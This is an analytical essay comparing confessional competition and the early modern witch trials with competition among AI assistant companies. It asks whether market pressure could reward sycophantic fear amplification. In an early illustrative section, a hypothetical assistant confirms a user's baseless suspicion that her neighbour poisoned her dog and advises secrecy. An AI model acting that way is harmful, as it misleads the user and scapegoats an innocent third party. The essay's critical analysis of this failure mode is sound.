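# Could Competition Among AI Assistants Reward Amplifying Users' Fears?

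## Witch trials, AI assistants and the question that connects them

Between about 1400 and 1750, courts in Europe tried roughly 100,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. The trials peaked between 1560 and 1630, when Catholic and Protestant rulers were fighting over which faith each territory should follow. In *Witch Trials*, the economists Leeson and Russ (2017) argued that the rival churches competed for followers by prosecuting people whom the public already feared.

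An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The companies that sell assistants compete hard for users, some of whom are already frightened or convinced that somebody is to blame for their troubles. If Leeson and Russ are right about the churches, do these companies also stand to gain by telling such people that their fears are justified? The comparison is about incentives and does not assume that a chat can do as much harm as a court that could torture people. Parts of the comparison may hold while others fail.

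### The trials

A witch trial was a criminal proceeding against a person suspected of doing harm by magic. Belief in harmful magic is very old and nearly universal, but in the fifteenth century learned writers began to describe witches as a secret sect in league with the Devil. In the encyclopedia article *Witch Hunts*, the historian Rita Voltmer lists five elements of the full charge: a pact with the Devil, sex with the Devil, flight, attendance at secret gatherings called Sabbats, and harmful magic.

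A suspect who was thought to belong to a sect, rather than to practise sorcery alone, was assumed to have accomplices. A court that used torture could force the suspect to name them, then arrest those people and torture them for more names. Voltmer writes that where belief in the Sabbat stayed weak, mass persecution was almost impossible because interrogators had no reason to ask for accomplices.

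Trials usually started with pressure from ordinary people. After hail ruined a crop or a child fell ill, neighbours would petition the authorities to act against someone they suspected. In parts of the Holy Roman Empire, a patchwork of mostly German-speaking territories, communities even appointed committees to collect evidence. Secular courts, rather than church courts, heard nearly all the cases. According to Macmillan's history textbook, the trials were secret but the executions were public, with the charges read aloud. By its estimate, women made up between 75 and 85 percent of those tried and executed.

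Most witch prosecutions took place after the Middle Ages. According to Leeson and Russ, Christian authorities from 900 to 1400 were unwilling to accept that witches existed, and in 1258 Pope Alexander IV had to issue a rule to prevent prosecutions. The first recorded hunts began near Lake Geneva around 1430. Hunting declined after 1520 or 1530 and increased again after 1560. Leeson and Russ place 60 percent of all prosecutions between 1560 and 1630, and more than half within 300 miles of Strasbourg, in present-day France. Voltmer dates the worst hunts slightly later, to 1580–1650, and notes that some regions continued trying witches until the second half of the eighteenth century.

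The Catholic prince-bishoprics (territories ruled by their bishops) of Würzburg and Bamberg executed around 1,200 and 900 people respectively. In nearby Eichstätt, almost 300 died between 1617 and 1631, according to The Conversation's *Five witchcraft myths debunked by an expert*. Protestant lands could be just as harsh. Lutheran Mecklenburg held more than 4,000 trials, and the Pays de Vaud, a Protestant district in what is now Switzerland with little more than 50,000 inhabitants, executed at least 1,700 people. Spain, Italy and Portugal largely avoided witch trials. Voltmer attributes perhaps ten executions to the Portuguese Inquisition.

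Most estimates put the number of people tried between 90,000 and 110,000. Leeson and Russ give the consensus among historians as 100,000 to 110,000, with about half executed. 15 Minute History's *Witch Hunting in Early Modern Europe*, a podcast interview with the historian Brian Levack, gives a round 100,000 and the same proportion. Macmillan's textbook gives a figure of as many as 200,000 trials, but its range for executions, 40,000 to 60,000, is close to the others. Voltmer estimates 30,000 to 60,000 executions and points out that this count leaves out people lynched by mobs and suspects who survived torture and went home damaged. Historians long ago refuted the figure of nine million that still circulates.

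The ranges are wide because many records have disappeared. Leeson and Russ combined 37 sources and found 43,240 accused people, less than half of the consensus total. For Germany, their records contain 6,887 deaths, while Voltmer estimates nearly 25,000 executions. Any statistical argument about the trials therefore rests on the surviving records.

### The Reformation and two peace treaties

For most of the Middle Ages, the Catholic Church had almost no rivals in western Europe. That changed with the Reformation, which began in 1517 when the German priest Martin Luther published his Ninety-five Theses against corruption in the Church. His ideas spread within a few years, and many rulers and subjects in Germany, Switzerland and northern Europe left Catholicism. Several Protestant churches emerged, and the largest on the Continent were the Lutheran and the Reformed (or Calvinist). People of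 the time called such a church a confession, after its written statement of belief, and "confessional competition" means the rivalry between these churches for the loyalty of people and rulers.

The Peace of Augsburg was an attempt to settle the religious rivalry inside the Empire after two wars. German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)* gives the terms. Each prince could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his land. Subjects who disagreed had to conform or emigrate, but could sell their goods before leaving. The treaty did not protect Calvinists, and it forbade rulers to convert each other's subjects. Leeson and Russ think the settlement inflamed the rivalry anyway, because princes kept trying to convert their neighbours' territories.

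The Peace of Westphalia (1648) ended the Thirty Years' War, which began as a conflict over religion and power in the Holy Roman Empire. It assigned each church property to whichever side had held it on 1 January 1624, and added the Reformed faith to the two that the Empire already recognised. According to German History in Documents and Images, it also ended rulers' right to make their subjects either conform or emigrate. Leeson and Russ treat 1648 as the point when the religious map became fixed, because a prince who converted could no longer change his territory's religion. But individual believers gained some freedom, including the right to worship privately at home in a faith their ruler did not share. Whether Westphalia reduced competition therefore depends partly on whether the churches were competing for princes or for ordinary people.

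### How companies train and sell assistants

An AI assistant is built on a language model, which first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This makes the model fluent but not yet very useful in conversation. Later, in preference training, the developer has the model write two or more answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer. Often a second model learns to imitate those judgments, so that the developer can score far more answers than people could read. The developer then adjusts the first model to produce more answers like the ones that score well. Developers also train models on written rules and on tasks with checkable results, such as writing computer programs that must run, so preferences are one influence among several.

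A preference rating records which answer a rater liked. Raters who know the subject will mark down a false answer, but those who cannot tell it is false may well favour whichever answer agrees with them. Training on such ratings can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the evidence warrants. Companies treat this as a defect, at least when it is obvious. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering.

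AI companies earn money in several ways. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and usage-based fees from developers who build on its models. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users in total, and advertising helps fund its free version. Each source of income rewards something different. Advertisers pay for attention, so advertising income should grow with engagement, meaning how often, how long and how regularly people use a product. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so the company mainly needs them not to cancel. An employer buying an assistant for its staff presumably wants correct work, and has little reason to pay for a product that agrees with employees when they are wrong.

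Advertising is still a small share of OpenAI's revenue. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reported that more than half of it came from business customers. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes the company's finance chief for the $3 billion figure, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season. Those two rates equal about 5 to 8 percent of revenue of about $40 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and holiday shopping inflated the higher figure. But advertising passed an annual rate of $1 billion only in August, so its share may not stay small for long.

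The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recent gains on its rival Anthropic to new models, price cuts and agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks for the user. Economists would call the new models and agents non-price competition, which means competing for customers through anything other than a lower price, such as better features, advertising or added services. If users like being agreed with, an agreeable manner is another form of non-price competition. It might matter even more for companion chatbots, which are sold mainly for company and don't have to get a spreadsheet or computer program right.

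### Telling a warning from an amplified fear

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her dog has vomited twice since a new neighbour moved in, that she has seen him standing near her fence, and that she thinks he is poisoning the dog. The assistant could answer that repeated vomiting can be serious, that some common garden products, such as slug pellets, are toxic to dogs, and that she should ring a vet today. This warning is accurate, and it may well make her more afraid, as it should.

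It could also say that watching a pet fall ill without knowing why is upsetting. This acknowledges her feeling without taking a position on the neighbour. Validation goes further by telling a user that a belief or feeling is justified, as in "You're right to suspect him." Many good answers would acknowledge a fear without validating the belief behind it.

Now suppose the assistant replies that her instincts are sound, that people who poison animals often behave like this, and that she should not let him know she is on to him. The assistant has learned nothing new, yet it treats her suspicion as nearly confirmed. This is fear amplification, which means making a fear stronger or more certain than the evidence supports. It is also scapegoating, because the reply blames a particular man for the harm without adequate evidence.

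Whether an alarming reply is a fair warning depends on the evidence. If the user had seen her neighbour throw meat over the fence the evening before her dog fell ill, it would be fair to tell her that he may have poisoned it. False reassurance can also do harm. If she had written that the dog was surely fine, a sycophantic assistant would have told her not to worry, and the dog might have died. A sycophantic assistant agrees with whatever the user already thinks, so its sycophancy amplifies fear only in people who are already afraid. An assistant could also amplify fear without sycophancy, by alarming somebody who had been calm. A measurement of how often assistants agree with their users is therefore useful but indirect evidence about fear amplification.

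### The chain

The worry that competition rewards this behaviour is really five separate claims.

1. **People hold a fear.** Villagers suspected their neighbours of witchcraft long before prosecutors took an interest. The dog's owner suspected hers before she opened the app.

2. **They can choose between suppliers.** Switching assistants takes a minute and often costs nothing. Under the Peace of Augsburg most subjects could change churches lawfully only by moving away, and the person with a real choice was usually the prince.

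3. **Confirming the fear wins them.** This is a claim about what people want, and it may be wrong. Somebody who is afraid of a lump in her breast probably wants to know what it is, and might drop an assistant that guessed badly in either direction.

4. **Suppliers notice and respond.** No one has to intend it. A company that trains on user ratings, or keeps whichever version brings more people back, could end up with a more alarming assistant without any employee having chosen one. A witch trial took a good deal more deciding, by officials who had to arrest and judge a particular person.

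5. **Someone else bears the cost.** The accused paid for the witch trials. In the example the neighbour pays with his reputation, but the owner pays too, if she watches the fence instead of calling the vet. Users who bear the cost themselves have a reason to leave once they discover it. Third parties are not customers, and have no subscription to cancel.

The argument from competition depends on all five, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. For instance, a user who rates an agreeable answer higher has not necessarily switched suppliers or even used the product more.

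Whether more competition would help also depends on which claim is false. If the third is false, competition would tend to reward accuracy, and more of it would help. If the second is false, assistants might still amplify fears, because a company with no rivals can train on ratings that reward flattery. But competition would not be the cause, so changing the number of competitors would do little about it.

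## How competing churches could have gained from prosecuting witches

Leeson and Russ start with the public demand for witch trials, which existed long before the authorities were willing to meet it. One historian they cite says that every village probably had several residents with a reputation for witchcraft. If so, the number of possible suspects did not differ much between Spain and Germany, or between 1400 and 1600. But rulers' willingness to prosecute them differed a great deal, and the theory tries to explain why.

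### What a church without rivals could ignore

Before the Reformation, a villager who wanted a neighbour tried for witchcraft had no other church to turn to if the Catholic Church did nothing. Trials could be very expensive, and holding them would have gained the Church few followers because nearly everyone already belonged to it. Leeson (2017) argued in *How Market Competition Created the Modern Witch* that the Church therefore had no reason to answer public calls for trials.

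When the Church did meet rivals, it used force. In the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries it declared two dissenting Christian movements, the Cathars and the Waldensians, to be heretics. It then sent a crusade and an inquisition against those who would not give in. Leeson and Russ call this coercive exclusion, in which a church gets rulers to outlaw the rival faith and then uses the threat of violence to win back followers. The strategy fails if rulers will not enforce the law.

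This happened with Luther. In 1521 the emperor, Charles V, condemned him as a heretic, banned his writings and offered a reward for his capture. In Spain, Italy and Portugal, where rulers and subjects were almost all loyal Catholics, inquisitions kept Protestantism out. But many German princes ignored the ban, and some became Lutherans themselves and so would not run inquisitions against their own church. The Peace of Augsburg then ruled out coercive exclusion in the Empire, and France partly legalised Protestantism in 1562 and again in 1598.

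A church that could not destroy its rivals had to make itself more attractive than they were. Protestant churches competed on price by replacing an array of Catholic taxes and fees with a simple tithe of 10 percent. Both sides also opened schools, and the Catholic Church declared more saints because saints were popular. Leeson and Russ argue that witch trials were another way to compete. A church that caught and punished witches appeared willing and able to protect people from the Devil, and people could take its success as a sign that God approved of it. "Church" here includes the princes and officials who sided with one denomination, since secular courts heard most cases.

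According to a footnote in the paper, trials may also have won people over by making a church seem to share the public's values, since it was giving them the prosecutions they wanted. This mechanism is probably the more relevant one for AI assistants, because an assistant cannot arrest the neighbour whom the dog's owner suspects, but it can seem to be on the owner's side.

Because trials cost money, the theory implies that churches would hold more of them where more followers were at stake. Leeson and Russ compare this to how American political parties campaign hardest in places either party could win.

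### Why the accused were usually fellow believers

Most people accused of witchcraft belonged, at least formally, to the same church as their prosecutors, although courts occasionally accused members of the rival church, for instance in the Spanish Netherlands. In the Empire, one reason was that the Peace of Augsburg forbade Catholic rulers to persecute Lutherans for their faith. Another reason, according to the theory, is that rulers held trials to impress the public, so a suspect's religion mattered little as long as people believed she was a witch.

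Inquisitions, by contrast, looked for people who had left the Catholic faith or never truly joined it. They showed little interest in witches. The Spanish Inquisition allowed barely two dozen executions for harmful witchcraft.

If witches had caused hail and disease, Protestants living near a Catholic town would also have benefited when the town burned one. Leeson and Russ liken this to a soft-drink company's free samples, which go to its competitor's customers as well as its own. Such a giveaway attracts followers only if people know who is behind it, so publicity was essential. Rumours spread while officials investigated. Executions drew hundreds and sometimes thousands of people, and clergy often preached about witchcraft beforehand. After Wittenberg burned four people on one day in 1540, a woodcut of their mutilated bodies spread the news to the rest of the town. In Schongau, where the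 authorities prosecuted about 60 people, an official asked for a permanent monument to the trials but did not get one.

A conversation with an AI assistant usually has no audience, so if assistants gain users by confirming fears, they must do it mainly by pleasing the person in the chat, and perhaps through what that person tells friends.

### How trials in one territory put pressure on its neighbours

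At Christmas 1628, people in Protestant Wertheim, in southern Germany, petitioned their count to prosecute more witches. They told him that many places, "especially Bamberg and Würzburg", were starting to "uproot this weed", and he did as they asked. Historisches Lexikon Bayerns' *Persecution of witches* dates the most intense hunts in those two Catholic territories to 1626–1630. In those years, Lutheran clergy in Saxe-Coburg also cited Würzburg to press for more arrests.

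Leeson and Russ interpret these cases as competition, because a Protestant ruler who did less than his Catholic neighbours risked looking like a weaker protector. The Wertheim petition shows that trials in one territory could increase demand in another. But the passage they quote doesn't mention changing church, and the count may have had other reasons to agree. According to Historisches Lexikon Bayerns, refusing such demands could lead to unrest and lynchings, including in the Tauber valley, which ends at Wertheim. People in the region also played rival authorities off against each other to get the persecutions they wanted. That would have given them some power over their rulers even if nobody converted.

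The religious motive is clearer in Livonia, on the Baltic, where the Lutheran superintendent Hermann Samson began a campaign against witches to dissuade people from returning to Catholicism. Another of the paper's examples is Johann VII von Schönenberg, the archbishop of Trier. Witch-hunting was not especially intense in the lands he already ruled, but he supported it elsewhere in his archdiocese, particularly where he was trying to extend his authority. This looks like competition, though perhaps for territory as much as for believers.

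### What the theory predicts

Anyone can find a few rulers who fit a theory, so Leeson and Russ also drew four predictions from theirs:

1. Trials should begin to increase in the early sixteenth century, when Protestantism arrived.
2. They should increase further from the middle of that century, when legal recognition made Protestantism a lasting competitor.
3. They should decline in the middle of the seventeenth century, after the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religious map.
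4. They should be common in contested places, such as Germany and Switzerland, and rare where the Catholic Church was secure, such as Spain and Italy.

The dates of the trials fit this explanation fairly well. The records the two economists collected include almost no trials from around 1500. The number climbed slowly from the 1520s, rose steeply around 1555, fell around 1650 and was back to its earlier level by about 1700. More than two-thirds of the trials took place between 1550 and 1650.

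The early rise is the least secure part of this account. Oster's *Witchcraft, Weather and Economic Growth in Renaissance Europe* (2004) describes a lull in trials from the end of the fifteenth century to the middle of the sixteenth, so any increase after Luther must have been small at first. There were also some trials in the fifteenth century, when the Catholic Church had hardly any competition. Leeson and Russ point out that these clustered in a mountainous area between Lyon, Lucerne and Freiburg, where remnants of the Cathar and Waldensian movements lived.

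The broad geography of the trials also fits. Germany had 38 percent of the people tried, while Spain, Italy, Portugal and Ireland together had 6 percent. *Witch Trials and Confessional Conflicts (1300-1850)* (German History in Documents and Images, 2025) maps the overlap between witch hunts and religious conflicts, but it uses the same data, so it does not independently confirm the pattern.

### Using battles to measure competition

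A proper test of the theory would require the number of Catholics and Protestants in each territory in each decade. No such figures exist for Europe as a whole, so Leeson and Russ assumed that churches competed hardest where their followers were fighting each other. They counted 424 confessional battles from nine wars of religion between 1522 and 1654. In England and Scotland the two sides were rival Protestant factions, which the theory also covers.

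They compare these battles with their trial records, which cover 43,240 accused people in 21 countries from 1300 to 1850. The main test covers 1500 to 1699. Each observation is one country in one decade, such as France in the 1580s.

Battles are a rough measure of competition. Switzerland tried 9,796 people in these records, more than any country except Germany, yet it had only four of the battles. The Netherlands had 54 battles and tried 369 people. Trials also peaked around 1590 and again around 1610, even though battles became less frequent between about 1585 and 1615.

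Leeson and Russ explain the gap as a religious "cold war" in which the two sides were preparing to fight. Protestant states in the Empire formed a military alliance in 1608, and Catholic states formed one in 1609. This is plausible, but if competition could be fierce while battles were few, critics could fairly ask what pattern of battles would have counted against the theory.

### How many more trials went with each battle

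The basic result is that each extra battle in a country and decade went with about 8 percent more people tried for witchcraft. Leeson and Russ got this from a regression, a statistical method that finds the line that best fits the data. They used the natural logarithm of the number of people tried, so the line describes proportional changes:

ln(people tried) = constant + 0.078 × battles

One extra battle multiplies the expected number of people tried by exp(0.078), or about 1.08. Ten extra battles multiply it by exp(0.78), or about 2.18, so a country that would otherwise have tried 100 people in a decade would have tried about 218. Ten is well above the average of fewer than two battles per country per decade, although one country had 62 in a single decade.

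This comparison could mislead. Perhaps Germany had more trials than Spain because of its courts, and happened to have more battles too. Fixed effects remove differences like this. Country fixed effects compare each country with its own average, which removes the effect of anything permanent about it, such as an old legal tradition. Decade fixed effects remove the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally in a given decade, such as a run of cold years across Europe.

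With both kinds included, the estimate is 0.031, so each extra battle is associated with about 3 percent more people tried. With ten extra battles, a country that would have tried 100 people would be expected to try about 136 (exp(0.31) ≈ 1.36).

Leeson and Russ consider the lower figure conservative, partly because country fixed effects discard the contrast between Spain, which stayed loyal to the Catholic Church, and Germany, which did not. This is reasonable, but the contrast could also reflect many other lasting differences between the two countries. The 3 percent figure is therefore safer to use, and it is still statistically significant, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce it.

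In the simplest regression, battles explain only about 6 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the number of people tried. A model with both kinds of fixed effects explains 74 percent, but most of the improvement comes from adding the country effects, so the country where a trial took place predicts the scale of prosecution much better than the number of battles does.

### Checks on the result

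Leeson and Russ also added battles from the following two decades to the regression. If some places were simply troubled for generations, with frequent wars and frequent witch trials but no link between them, these later battles should also be associated with more of the earlier trials. The estimates for later battles were less than half the size of the estimate for battles in the same decade as the trials and were not statistically significant, while the same-decade estimate barely changed. This counts against that explanation, but something else could still have increased both battles and trials in the same decade, or war could have led to trials by spreading hunger and disorder.

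The data use modern countries, but early modern borders moved often, so the two economists also divided the map into squares 250 kilometres on each side and repeated the analysis. Each extra battle in a square was associated with about 10 percent more people tried, or between 6 and 7 percent with fixed effects for squares and decades. These estimates are slightly larger than those for countries, and the check with later battles again gave the expected result. But nobody knows how many people lived in each square, so this version cannot adjust for population.

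They also looked at 1500 to 1549 alone, to see whether the pattern held before the Peace of Augsburg. It did, but 20 of the 27 battles in that small sample were in Germany, and 17 of those were in the 1520s. The two economists advise against relying on the size of these estimates.

Missing records may be a bigger problem. Of the 420 possible combinations of country and decade, only 233 have any record of a trial, and the main analysis leaves out the other 187. Some of those probably had no trials, but others may have had trials whose records are lost. In an appendix, Leeson and Russ instead counted every gap as zero trials. Most of the estimates grew or stayed about the same, but those adjusted for population were no longer statistically significant once the regression included fixed effects. In the version using map squares, the later battles, which should have had no link to trials, became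 weakly significant. The overall link remains, but the results are less consistent than in the main analysis.

### Weather, income and weak government

The best-known rival explanation is bad weather. The witch trials took place during an unusually cold period in Europe that climate historians call the Little Ice Age. Cold ruined harvests and drove fish away from northern waters. People did not know why the weather had changed, but many believed witches could control it, so witches were an obvious group to blame.

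Oster tested this idea with trials from 11 regions of Europe between 1520 and 1770. Because the regions differed greatly in size, Oster measured temperature and trials in standard deviations, which reflect how much each region's figures usually varied. When a decade was one standard deviation colder, trials were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The relationship held after adjusting for each decade, and also when Oster left out any one region. Yearly records from Geneva also showed more trials after three cold years, though that result was only marginally significant.

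None of the 11 regions was in Germany, where the most prosecutions took place. Leeson and Russ repeated the test with the same weather data and their own larger set of trials, first for the seven countries containing those regions and then with Germany added. Colder weather was still associated with more trials, but the relationship was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. They don't claim that this disproves the weather hypothesis, because historical temperatures are hard to measure and decade fixed effects may absorb much of the Europe-wide cooling.

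Popular summaries left this caution out. The Economic History Society's *The 'Witch Craze' of 16th & 17th Century Europe* (2018) says that bad weather and similar factors "were not in fact important". Leeson later wrote that weather had no relationship with the trials, but he also gave two arguments that do not depend on the regression. The Great Famine of the early fourteenth century killed huge numbers of people without setting off witch hunts. Neighbouring places, which must have had similar weather, often held very different numbers of trials.

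Poverty could have led people to blame witches even when the weather was fine. To test this, Leeson and Russ used craftsmen's wages and the share of people living in towns, which tends to be higher in richer countries. They also tested whether weak governments failed to restrain local courts, using tax revenue per person as a sign of a government's strength. The table compares a one-standard-deviation increase in battles with a one-standard-deviation change in each rival factor.

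| Rival factor | Observations | More people tried with more battles | More people tried with a change in the rival factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colder weather | 143, or 168 with Germany | 27–46% | 8–16%, not significant |
| Fewer people in towns | 218 | 49% | 23% |
| Lower wages | 111 | 48% | 67% |
| Lower tax revenue | 58 | 50% | 47% |

Battles are much more strongly associated with prosecutions than weather is, but the comparison with income and tax revenue is close. Lower wages are associated with a larger increase in prosecutions than battles are, and lower tax revenue with an almost equal one. When Leeson and Russ adjusted for population, living outside towns was also associated with a larger increase than battles, 60 percent compared with 39. Wages and tax revenue were no longer statistically significant after that adjustment, whereas battles stayed significant throughout. Battles are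 therefore the most consistent of these factors, but their association is not always the largest. The paper's abstract describes weather, income and state capacity as unimportant compared with religious competition, which is a stronger claim than the results for income support.

These comparisons also favour battles slightly, because they include decade fixed effects but not country fixed effects. The main analysis gave its larger estimate, about 8 percent per battle, when country effects were left out.

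A final regression included all the factors at once. Only England and France had data on every factor, which left 33 observations and excluded Germany and Switzerland, which together account for about 61 percent of the people tried. The coefficient on battles remained positive and statistically significant, but the two economists draw no conclusions about the size of the effect from so few cases.

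Leeson and Russ had no data on torture, so they could not test its role. They argue that its timing does not match that of the great hunts, since European courts used torture regularly from the early thirteenth century, long before the hunts. They think it probably affected how many suspects were executed more than how many were tried.

They also estimated how strong unmeasured factors would have to be to explain away their result. The lowest estimate was 2.6 times as strong as the measured ones. That is reassuring only if the measured factors are a good guide to the unmeasured ones, and historians have proposed several causes that are hard to quantify.

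### Why the trials continued after 1650

Witch trials fell sharply after the Peace of Westphalia reduced competition between churches, but they continued for another 50 years. If competition caused the trials, this delay needs explaining. Leeson and Russ suggest that after more than a century of trials, people had grown used to their church protecting them from witches, so a church could not easily stop holding trials even when it no longer needed them as advertising. The trials then died out as the scientific revolution weakened belief in witchcraft.

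This explanation is plausible, but the two economists did not test it. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory now also fits trials that continue without much competition. If the explanation is right, the expectations people formed under competition do not fade quickly when competition is reduced.

### Show trials and Salem

Leeson and Russ think the same logic applies well beyond the witch trials. They argue that people competing for followers have often used public trials to advertise their power. Their examples include Stalin's show trials of the late 1930s, Mao's trials of landlords, and the trial in 897 of a dead pope, Formosus, whose successor had the corpse propped up on a throne and questioned. They acknowledge that Stalin's trials differed in an important way, because he used them to kill his rivals, while witch trials mostly killed people who were not rivals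 to anyone. Leeson has since suggested that competition between American political parties may also explain the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, but he offered no data.

The closest parallel is Salem, in colonial Massachusetts, where Puritan ministers were competing for congregants when the witch trials began in 1692. *The economics of Puritanism's treatment of bewitchment* (2020) refers to a long line of work arguing that ministers, including Samuel Parris of Salem Village, used the panic to increase church attendance and their own wealth.

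Salem and the show trials make the theory more believable but do not test it, because Leeson and Russ picked cases in which rivals competed and somebody held a public trial. A test would also need to count the cases in which rivals competed just as hard but nobody held one.

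## What historians and later studies dispute

Historians considered religious rivalry as a cause of the witch trials long before economists did. Leeson and Russ acknowledge that nearly every major study of the trials mentions it and that most dismiss its importance, too hastily in their view. Nobody appears to have published a direct critique of their paper or a re-analysis of its main regressions, so the case against it comes from historians' work on particular territories and from later statistical studies of related questions.

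### Trials without battles

If battles measure competition, countries with fewer battles should have had fewer trials. Switzerland had many trials but few battles, and the Netherlands had many battles but few trials. Finland and Norway don't fit either. Finland had no confessional battles, yet Leeson and Russ have records of 710 people tried there, in a population of about 200,000. That is 3,550 per million, a higher rate than anywhere except Switzerland and Scotland. Norway also had no battles, but it tried 1,726 people per million, compared with 1,373 in Germany. Finland and Norway were both firmly Lutheran, so there were few Catholics to compete with.

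Voltmer explains the Finnish trials without mentioning a rival church. Belief in a sect of Devil-worshipping witches reached Finland only in the 1660s, after the Peace of Westphalia. A judge named Nils Psilander, who had encountered German ideas about witchcraft at university, did much to spread it. Large hunts in northern Sweden between 1668 and 1676 then set off severe trials among Finland's Swedish speakers.

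Spain poses a different problem for the theory, which predicts few trials there. The same records show 229 people tried per million, slightly more than the 225 in France, which had eight times as many battles. The two countries differed much more in how the trials ended. The records list 1,663 deaths in France and one in Spain, although the true Spanish figure was higher. Spanish courts were lenient mainly towards people already on trial, which a regression on the number of people tried cannot detect.

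The best reply is that random errors in a measure usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so a poor measure of competition should hide an effect rather than create one. The lower estimate, about 3 percent more people tried per battle, also compares each country only with itself in other decades, so the lasting difference between the Swiss and the Dutch cannot affect it. Churches could also compete hard without fighting. In Switzerland, Cardinal Carlo Borromeo hunted witches energetically while trying to win converts to Catholicism.

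But the errors are probably not random. Most of the Dutch battles, for instance, were part of a war of independence from Spain, so they reflect a political revolt as well as a religious contest.

### Who was competing, and for whom

The theory requires a supplier who holds the trials and a customer who might change sides, and both are hard to identify in the Holy Roman Empire. A German bishop often had a diocese, where he was responsible for people's souls, and a separate, smaller territory that he ruled as a prince. The bishop of Konstanz's diocese stretched from the Alps to north of Stuttgart, but he governed only a small territory beside Lake Constance. Many of the Catholics whom a bishop might lose to the Lutherans therefore lived under another ruler's courts. Even in the territories that bishops ruled, the historian Dillinger points out in *Germany*, the criminal courts were secular.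 Laymen staffed them and applied secular law, and the courts had no connection with the Inquisition.

Dillinger also casts doubt on one of the main examples of competition, the archbishop of Trier, whose own lands supposedly saw less witch-hunting than the places where he wanted more authority. Courts in his own lands executed about 700 people, almost 90 percent of the accused, in two waves that began in the 1580s and the 1620s. Voltmer lists Trier among the centres of the most extreme hunts in Europe. If these figures are right, there was little difference between his own lands and the places where he wanted more authority.

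Many of the customers ran the hunts themselves, taking over part of the supplier's job rather than choosing between rival suppliers of justice. In villages near the Rhine, Moselle and Saar, people made a covenant and elected a committee to find witches. The committee heard witnesses, hired lawyers and brought charges on behalf of the whole village, and some villages introduced a witch tax to pay for it. One official boasted that his committee was like a pack of hounds he took hunting, but Dillinger thinks the committee was driving the official and would have turned on him if he had been too slow.

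Events in 1602 also make it more likely that the count of Wertheim gave in to the 1628 petition out of fear of unrest. That year, villagers in the county tried to force a reluctant lord to hunt witches. They passed round a wooden staff, and everyone who supported the hunt cut a notch in it. Peasant rebels had traditionally recruited supporters in the same way, and the government became very nervous.

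Some rulers and politicians did compete for support by backing witch trials, but their rivals often shared their religion. The prince abbot of St Maximin, a tiny state near Trier, was trying to stay independent of the archbishop of Trier, who was also Catholic. The abbot could not risk alienating the local witch-hunting committees, and they burned hundreds of people.

In the Protestant city of Reutlingen, the rivals were local politicians. Between the 1590s and the 1660s, they fought to replace the ruling group on the town council whenever it retired, and some tried to win public support by calling for decisive action against witches. Once the winners had secured their position, the trials stopped, and sometimes the new leaders helped to end them.

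Leeson and Russ could fairly cite Reutlingen as support, since they argue that political leaders, as well as churches, can use public trials to advertise themselves. It may be better evidence for their mechanism than most of their own examples, because the trials rose and fell with the political contest. But it weakens the claim that rivalry between churches drove the hunts, because no politician there was offering voters a different church.

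### Neighbours with opposite records

Some territories executed hundreds of people while the territory next door executed almost nobody. Dillinger gives these examples:

| Heavier hunting | Executions | Lighter hunting nearby | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| County of Hohenberg | About 440 | Duchy of Württemberg | About 180 |
| Baden-Baden | More than 270 | Baden-Durlach | Fewer than 10 |
| City of Reutlingen | More than 50 | City of Ulm | About 10 |
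| Electorate of Trier | About 700 | Palatinate | None |

The first contrast is even greater when adjusted for population. Hohenberg had about 15,000 inhabitants and Württemberg about 430,000, so Hohenberg executed roughly 70 times as many people per capita.

Religious rivalry does not easily explain these differences. Reutlingen and Ulm were both Protestant and only 70 kilometres apart. Catholic Hohenberg and Lutheran Württemberg shared a border, so both should have felt the pressure to compete. A defender of the theory could argue that a small territory had more to fear from a large neighbour than the reverse, which might explain Hohenberg but not Ulm.

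Dillinger thinks the main difference was administrative. Where hunts were severe, a small court or committee could take a suspect from accusation to execution without outside review. Voltmer similarly concludes that political and legal fragmentation had the most influence on how severe the hunts were, and that the authorities' religion had less. The historian Brian Levack, whose survey of the subject Leeson and Russ cite, also concluded that local courts tended to prosecute witches more aggressively than central courts.

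Voltmer's point that Catholic, Lutheran and Calvinist rulers could all be either harsh or restrained weakens the competition theory less than it seems to. The theory predicts that both Catholics and Protestants would hunt witches, so it does not depend on one church being worse than the other.

The point about fragmentation is more serious, because Leeson and Russ concluded that weak government mattered less than religious competition. They tested this with tax revenue from Austria, England, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, but not from Germany or Switzerland, where most of the people in their records stood trial. So they never tested the weak-government explanation in the places where historians think it matters most. They also had tax figures for only four decades between 1500 and 1699, and filled each gap with the previous decade's figure.

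Their weather test has a similar limitation, because average temperatures for large regions cannot show which villages lost their grapes. According to Dillinger, Germany's worst hunts took place in wine-growing regions such as Franconia and the Moselle valley, where a single frost or hailstorm could ruin the crop. German witch hunters were more interested in weather magic than in any other kind. The unusually warm shores of Lake Constance had fewer trials. Still, Dillinger regards bad harvests as only the background to the hunts, since neighbouring areas with similar weather had very different records of witch-hunting.

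Levack, Dillinger, Voltmer and most other historians therefore think that several causes combined to produce the witch hunts. Voltmer lists belief in a secret sect, hardship, sermons and books that spread fear, popular pressure, willing authorities, and torture. A severe hunt did not need all of them in equal strength. Leeson and Russ point out that much of the historical literature explains particular trials, whereas they want to explain why trials increased across Europe. The distinction is reasonable, because religious competition could have raised the number of trials in general while local courts determined where they got out of control. The two views conflict mainly when Leeson and Russ describe the other factors as unimportant.

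### Whether religious zeal caused both the wars and the trials

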